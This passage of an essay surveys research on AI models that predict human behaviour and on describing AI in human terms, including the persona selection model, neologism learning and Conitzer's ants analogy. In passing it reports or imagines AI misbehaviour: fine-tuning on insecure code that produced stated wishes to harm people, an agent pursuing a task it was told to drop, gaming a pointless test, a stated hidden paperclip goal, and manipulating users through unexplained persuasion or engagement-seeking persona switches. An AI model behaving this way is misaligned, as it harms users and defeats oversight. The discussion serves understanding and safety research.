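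*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to answer J. Centaur predicted people's actual choices significantly worse than it had with the original instructions, but still better than the psychologists' models in all four experiments. The paper concludes that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the rest of each record showed the person repeatedly pressing other keys, so a sensible observer would also have stopped expecting J. The test is better evidence that Centaur can predict choices without correct instructions than that it cannot understand them.

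Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough test on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed information step by step and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

R = (chance score − score with information removed) / (chance score − score with the full record)

R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than chance. Across 27 experiments, R was 0.84 without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and to −0.26 when little remained except the choices. So on average, earlier choices alone were not enough. The negative figures need some caution, because a model that merely lacked information could have given every option an equal chance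 and scored 0. These models instead put too much probability on the wrong options, perhaps partly because the altered records looked so unlike their training data.

Centaur thus appears to use much more than people's answering habits, if the smaller models are a fair guide. It is less clear how well this ability carries over to new tasks. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 models predicted people better than the best model without the special training. However, Binz and colleagues found in their 2026 study that Centaur kept a clear advantage over Llama on new tasks. They also found that giving other language models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely improved predictions of that person's choices.

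Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving as they would. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a gambling task in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then only 20% of the time. A program that expects a player to repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, but if it plays by itself it will never adapt to the change. When Centaur played, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more, although it was worse at predicting choices. The choices being predicted came from a simple learning program, not from people. But Centaur also made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning. A system with this weakness might predict a person well until their goal changed.

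*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, which is to continue a story about somebody taking part in a study. That is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, and Oh and Gobet say that models of this kind "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". It is a weaker reason to deny that Centaur represents people in human terms, because Llama had learned from a huge amount of human writing before it was trained to become Centaur, and a system can use concepts that nobody has stated for it. Centaur is therefore not a clear example of a system that predicts people without using human concepts. Its experiments also reveal little about goals, since the instructions given to both the participant and Centaur usually state the participant's goal.

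### What people would lose

An AI could, in principle, predict people in terms that nobody recognised. Whether it would then lack understanding depends on whether someone could translate its model into terms people recognise. Binz and colleagues did this on a small scale with Centaur. People had chosen between pairs of products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model produced the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and found that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. When they changed the rule to weigh the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability together, it predicted about as well as Centaur.

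The new rule improved the researchers' understanding but did not change Centaur. Where such a translation exists, the only problem with an unfamiliar model is communicating it. A comparison of Davidson's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies here. He accepted that different interpretations of a person can fit the evidence equally well, and likened them to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

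Sometimes an AI's model of a person may contain no understanding to translate into terms people would recognise. Suppose an AI sees Miriam get her flu vaccination and expects her to get another next year. She then tells it that she went only because her employer insisted. A friend who believed her would revise several expectations, concluding that she will probably skip the vaccination if she changes jobs and that a leaflet about the dangers of flu is unlikely to sway her. An AI could make the same revisions using internal quantities that people wouldn't recognise, if some of them tracked her reasons. If it changed only its forecast for next year, it would have failed to understand why she went, and explaining its workings better would not fix that.

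Even if the AI understood Miriam perfectly, it might use a phrase that it has found makes her 12 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, without being able to tell her why the phrase works. She could not judge whether it gave her a good reason, or point out that it rested on a mistake about her. This is a serious failure of communication, because the AI can influence her while she has no way to argue back.

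The participation view gives another reason to think Miriam's own terms matter. If McGeer is right that people often make up their minds while saying what they want, Miriam may not have decided how she felt about vaccinations until somebody asked. She would have decided by considering whether flu worried her and whether she resented her employer's rule. Those thoughts, in those terms, would then be among the causes of what she does next year. An AI need not think about her in the same terms, but a causal model that left them out would omit some of the causes of her behaviour.

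## Whether people must describe AI in human terms to understand it

Miriam's own terms matter because the thoughts she has in those terms help cause what she does. People trying to understand an AI system face a similar question about their own terms. They can say that it "wants" or "believes" something, but people developed these words to describe one another, and the words may not fit a machine.

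Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties to things that are not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews how easily people do this. In a classic experiment, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described chases, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding it did not have. Language models make anthropomorphism more tempting because until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation.

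The opposite error is to dismiss a system's psychology because the system is not human. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) calls this mind blindness, and calls the first error mind projection. Taking a chatbot's apology as proof of remorse would be mind projection. An example of mind blindness would be ignoring signs that an AI agent is still pursuing a task it was told to drop, on the assumption that machines have no goals.

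### What human terms predict

Some of the disagreement is about the word "want". Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's definition, under which an AI wants something if its outward behaviour can reasonably be seen as fulfilling an aim. People already use the word this way when they say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, whatever the cat may feel. Cheung recommends this weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict behaviour, and rejects a strong kind that assumes an AI is like a person in every respect. The strong kind leads to bad predictions, such as that an AI agent won't go to great lengths to pass a pointless test because no sensible person would.

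The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) that explanations of AI need something like beliefs and desires, because knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. If the concept of war is active, the system may believe that a war has started, or it may have the goal of starting one. These possibilities call for very different responses, and the words "believe" and "goal" distinguish them.

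Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a program that would examine an AI system's computation and list the system's main goals and judgements as they change. An entry for a chess program might record that its goal is to win, that it gives a certain queen move an 80% chance of winning, and that it therefore adopts the goal of making that move. Nobody can build a full log yet, but researchers can examine an AI system's computation in far more detail than they can examine a brain. Examining the computation could help with the perverse planner problem, since two systems that behave identically may compute their actions differently.

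One alternative to describing an AI model in human terms is to describe its computation completely. Anyone with the model's weights already has such a description, but it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and predict how the model will respond to an unusual request. A description such as "it wants to pass the test" omits almost all of that detail, but a person can use it to make a prediction in seconds.

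### Why the terms work for an assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, suggest why describing AI in human terms predicts so much of its behavior. A language model first learns to continue text written by people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue this story well, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Developers then train the model to write the part of one character, the Assistant. On this account, people can describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals for the same reason that they can describe David's. Marks and colleagues warn that it is "fraught" to attribute beliefs or goals to the underlying model, which is more like the author of the story.

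Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a company statement, says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant without it.

The best evidence comes from narrow training. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. This is easier to explain if the training changes the Assistant's character than if it only teaches a habit of writing bad code, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to bully.

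The original result surprised researchers, who explained it in human terms only afterwards. But that explanation also fits what researchers have found inside models. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that controlled this kind of misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Human descriptions of AI may also become more accurate because models are trained on them. Asked to continue a thought about its secret goal, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in its later training would have encouraged that goal. They cite research in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to a model's training text made the assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of harmful AI made it behave worse. This effect resembles mindshaping,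 in which people become easier to interpret partly by coming to fit others' descriptions of them.

### Where the terms mislead

Marks and colleagues also describe behaviour that is hard to predict in human terms. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. A person who did this might be lying or joking, but the model more likely has a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Other models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while solving much harder problems correctly.

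Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the author rather than the character, as when a novelist who is bad at chemistry gives a brilliant chemist the wrong boiling point for water. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to test, because human-like behaviour supports it and most other behaviour counts as poor writing. They do name some evidence that would count against it, such as text that served some purpose other than portraying the character.

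One of their own experiments suggests that the character and the author are hard to separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue, rather than answer, a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide whether the model got a harmless probability puzzle or a request to help poison a city's water. It wrote that the coin came up for the puzzle 88% of the time and for the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model that developers had turned into Claude typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

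The word "belief" can mislead too. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when it completed a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who relied on the ordinary meaning of "believes" would have predicted the first result but not the second.

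Chalmers accepts that belief and desire are crude categories that researchers may have to refine or replace. He also says an AI may represent things that no human language can express, in which case a thought log would need new notation. His argument therefore supports using beliefs and desires as a starting point for interpreting AI.

### Lessons from the study of animals

Psychologists who study animals have long worried about anthropomorphism. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain it. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony discover the trick by accident and improve with practice. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

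Morgan's canon, the rule that behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do, seems to favour the pattern-matching view of language models, but it is hard to say which explanation is lower. A model might pass false-belief tests by remembering thousands of stories, or by using a single mechanism for anything that can go out of date. Remembering stories requires less insight, but the single mechanism is arguably simpler, and the experiments with beliefs, photographs and Python lists support it.

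The philosopher Cameron Buckner has warned of the opposite mistake, which he calls anthropofabulation. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes it as combining a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. For example, someone would be making this mistake if they denied that a model has theory of mind because it fails four-layer questions, which people also mostly got wrong in the study by You and colleagues.

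Millière and Rathkopf add two biases that affect tests of language models. One is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, one study found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

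This is a good reason to find out why a model failed, but it could also become an excuse for any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which a model has to work out how one string of letters was changed and change another in the same way. Models did worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. Defenders replied that the new puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as code they can run. But people have to count too, and counting is arguably part of solving the puzzle. The defence is convincing only if the model succeeds when given help only with the counting. GPT-5.4 passed this kind of check in hide-and-seek, where it nearly always chose the best move once researchers told it what its opponent believed.

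The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it does not perform a task the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. Unlike a system that only looks up sums in a table, a system with a general method can add, even if no person has ever used that method. Similarly, it would be chauvinism to deny that a model tracks Alice's belief just because it also uses the same parts for Python lists.

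One might object that human minds are the only clear examples available, so researchers have to use them as the standard. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human abilities, but they think it may end with different categories that better explain what machines do well and badly.

### How to train a new word

Some researchers think people will need new words for the categories AI systems use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Even where their concepts seem to match, a familiar name can hide the differences. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar name would remind people that what the unit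 tracks probably differs from what they call sentiment.

They also think words have about the right level of detail. A record of everything a network computes is too detailed to use, and its test scores give too little information about how it will behave elsewhere. People can also combine a new word with old ones, as they did with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues developed a way to add such words to a language model. A model begins by replacing each token with a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a new token with an embedding of its own and put it in a set of requests. They pair each request with one response that shows the desired quality and one that does not. Training then adjusts the new embedding to make the model favour the first response over the second:

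choose E to minimise the average of L(request, preferred response, rejected response)

Here E is the new word's embedding, and L is a penalty that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the new word.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to get Google's Gemma model to write responses of a specified length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With an ordinary instruction that began "Ensure that", none of its responses to the test questions were the right length. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a trained new word, many more were.

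The second experiment trained a word for diversity, to get more varied answers from a model asked the same thing repeatedly. The test was to guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random n times finds it with probability

P = 1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Gemma almost always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

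Both experiments taught a human concept to a machine, and they show that a new word can give people more control, but nobody learned a machine's concept from them. A third experiment tried to learn a concept from the machine. Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between those it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" whatever the new word meant, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In the published example, the high-scoring kind of response was an effusive recipe for tiramisu, and the low-scoring kind was a refusal to give one. The word therefore revealed something about what Gemma rates as good, but the difference in scores was small.

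### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers and a colleague then asked models to explain words they had learned this way. They trained a newer Gemma model on seven words, each standing for a quality such as brevity, flattery or giving wrong answers. Although the model had seen only examples of each quality, it described the wrong-answer responses as having "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

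A fluent explanation may have nothing to do with how a model uses a word, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into a request in place of the word. They measured how far this moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

gap closed = (score − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

A result of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means it matched the examples. Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the longer explanations by summarizing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

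| Quality | New word | Longer explanation | First synonym offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the longer explanations worked almost as well as the words themselves. But some may not be evidence that Gemma could describe what it had learned. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word about "like", Gemini may have relied on Gemma's overuse of "like" in the questionnaire rather than on Gemma's own explanation.

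In an early, informal test, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced single-sentence answers, and it gave "lack". They took this for a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been exposed to the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call a word like "lack" a machine-only synonym. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the new word's answers better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

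The example of "lack" shows that an AI can use an English word in a way that no English speaker would expect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a system's descriptions of its own goals. If a system describes its goal as being "helpful", people will assume they know what the word means, and they are less likely to check than if it had used an unfamiliar word.

### Whether old words can explain a new one

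People find the word "doomscrolling" useful even though it is easy to explain in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be possible for any machine concept. They object that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. This is a good argument for new words, but it makes a weaker claim than their title suggests.

To show that a word expresses something existing language can't, researchers would need people to learn to use it correctly from examples after every explanation had failed. The table has no such case, because the researchers had described all seven qualities in English to produce the training examples. The explanation for frequent use of "like" worked badly, but anyone could write a better one.

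Another word in the follow-up study stood for responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when given the word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The word's definition is exact and in plain English, but it would hardly help a person pick out these responses, so people can have a definition of a machine's concept without being able to use the concept.

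Hewitt and colleagues describe research that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. This is good evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine, though these four were unusually well prepared.

People can also describe an AI in ordinary language without saying that it wants or believes anything. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch to a different character whenever a user loses interest. None of the characters wants to keep the user talking. The system as a whole does want this by Gowers's definition, but "want" implies more than the system may be able to do. A person who wanted someone's attention would look for new ways to get it if the old ones failed, while this system might only be able to switch characters. "It changes character when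 interest drops" predicts the system's behaviour better than "it wants attention" does, and it uses only concepts people already have.

### Conitzer's ants

All these methods assume that people could grasp a machine's concept if somebody found the right word or examples. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a case where this assumption fails. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, as people hope to get a superintelligent AI to serve humanity. The humans are willing to help, but the ants have such limited concepts that they can't tell the humans what to do.

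He tells the story through the memoirs of human servants. In the first, the humans do only what ants can conceive of, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so they cannot help when the colonies start to die. In the second, the humans act more freely and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants to have more anteaters to kill. The ants would be horrified, but nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

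In another memoir, the humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They eventually tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection, and a fungus kills many of the ants. Humans and ants can therefore share some vocabulary, but only for things the ants can already represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose a similar condition, that a successful new word refers to something just beyond the learner's present understanding. The chess concepts met this condition for the grandmasters, but an anteater farm is too far beyond an ant's understanding for any word to convey it.

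In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact to discover, because ants that understood such a journey would be very different from actual ants. The woman in the corridor might have no preference between the doors until somebody asks her, but she can then form one. An ant cannot form a preference about space travel. If the council instead gave the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

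People are not in the ants' position with today's AI systems, and they may never be. People can build new concepts out of old ones, ask questions and teach one another what they learn. Conitzer considers whether these abilities would let people understand even a much more intelligent system, but he doubts that people can understand everything important, since they still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. The example also supports the opposite view, because physicists invented a mathematical language for quantum physics and use it to make very accurate predictions. They can also tell people who do not know the mathematics what a quantum device will do.

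People might therefore be able to judge some of an AI's plans by their results without understanding how the plans work. The ants could not understand the farm, but they could understand that an anteater was beside their nest, and object to that. They could not judge a journey at close to the speed of light this way, because they could not understand its result either.
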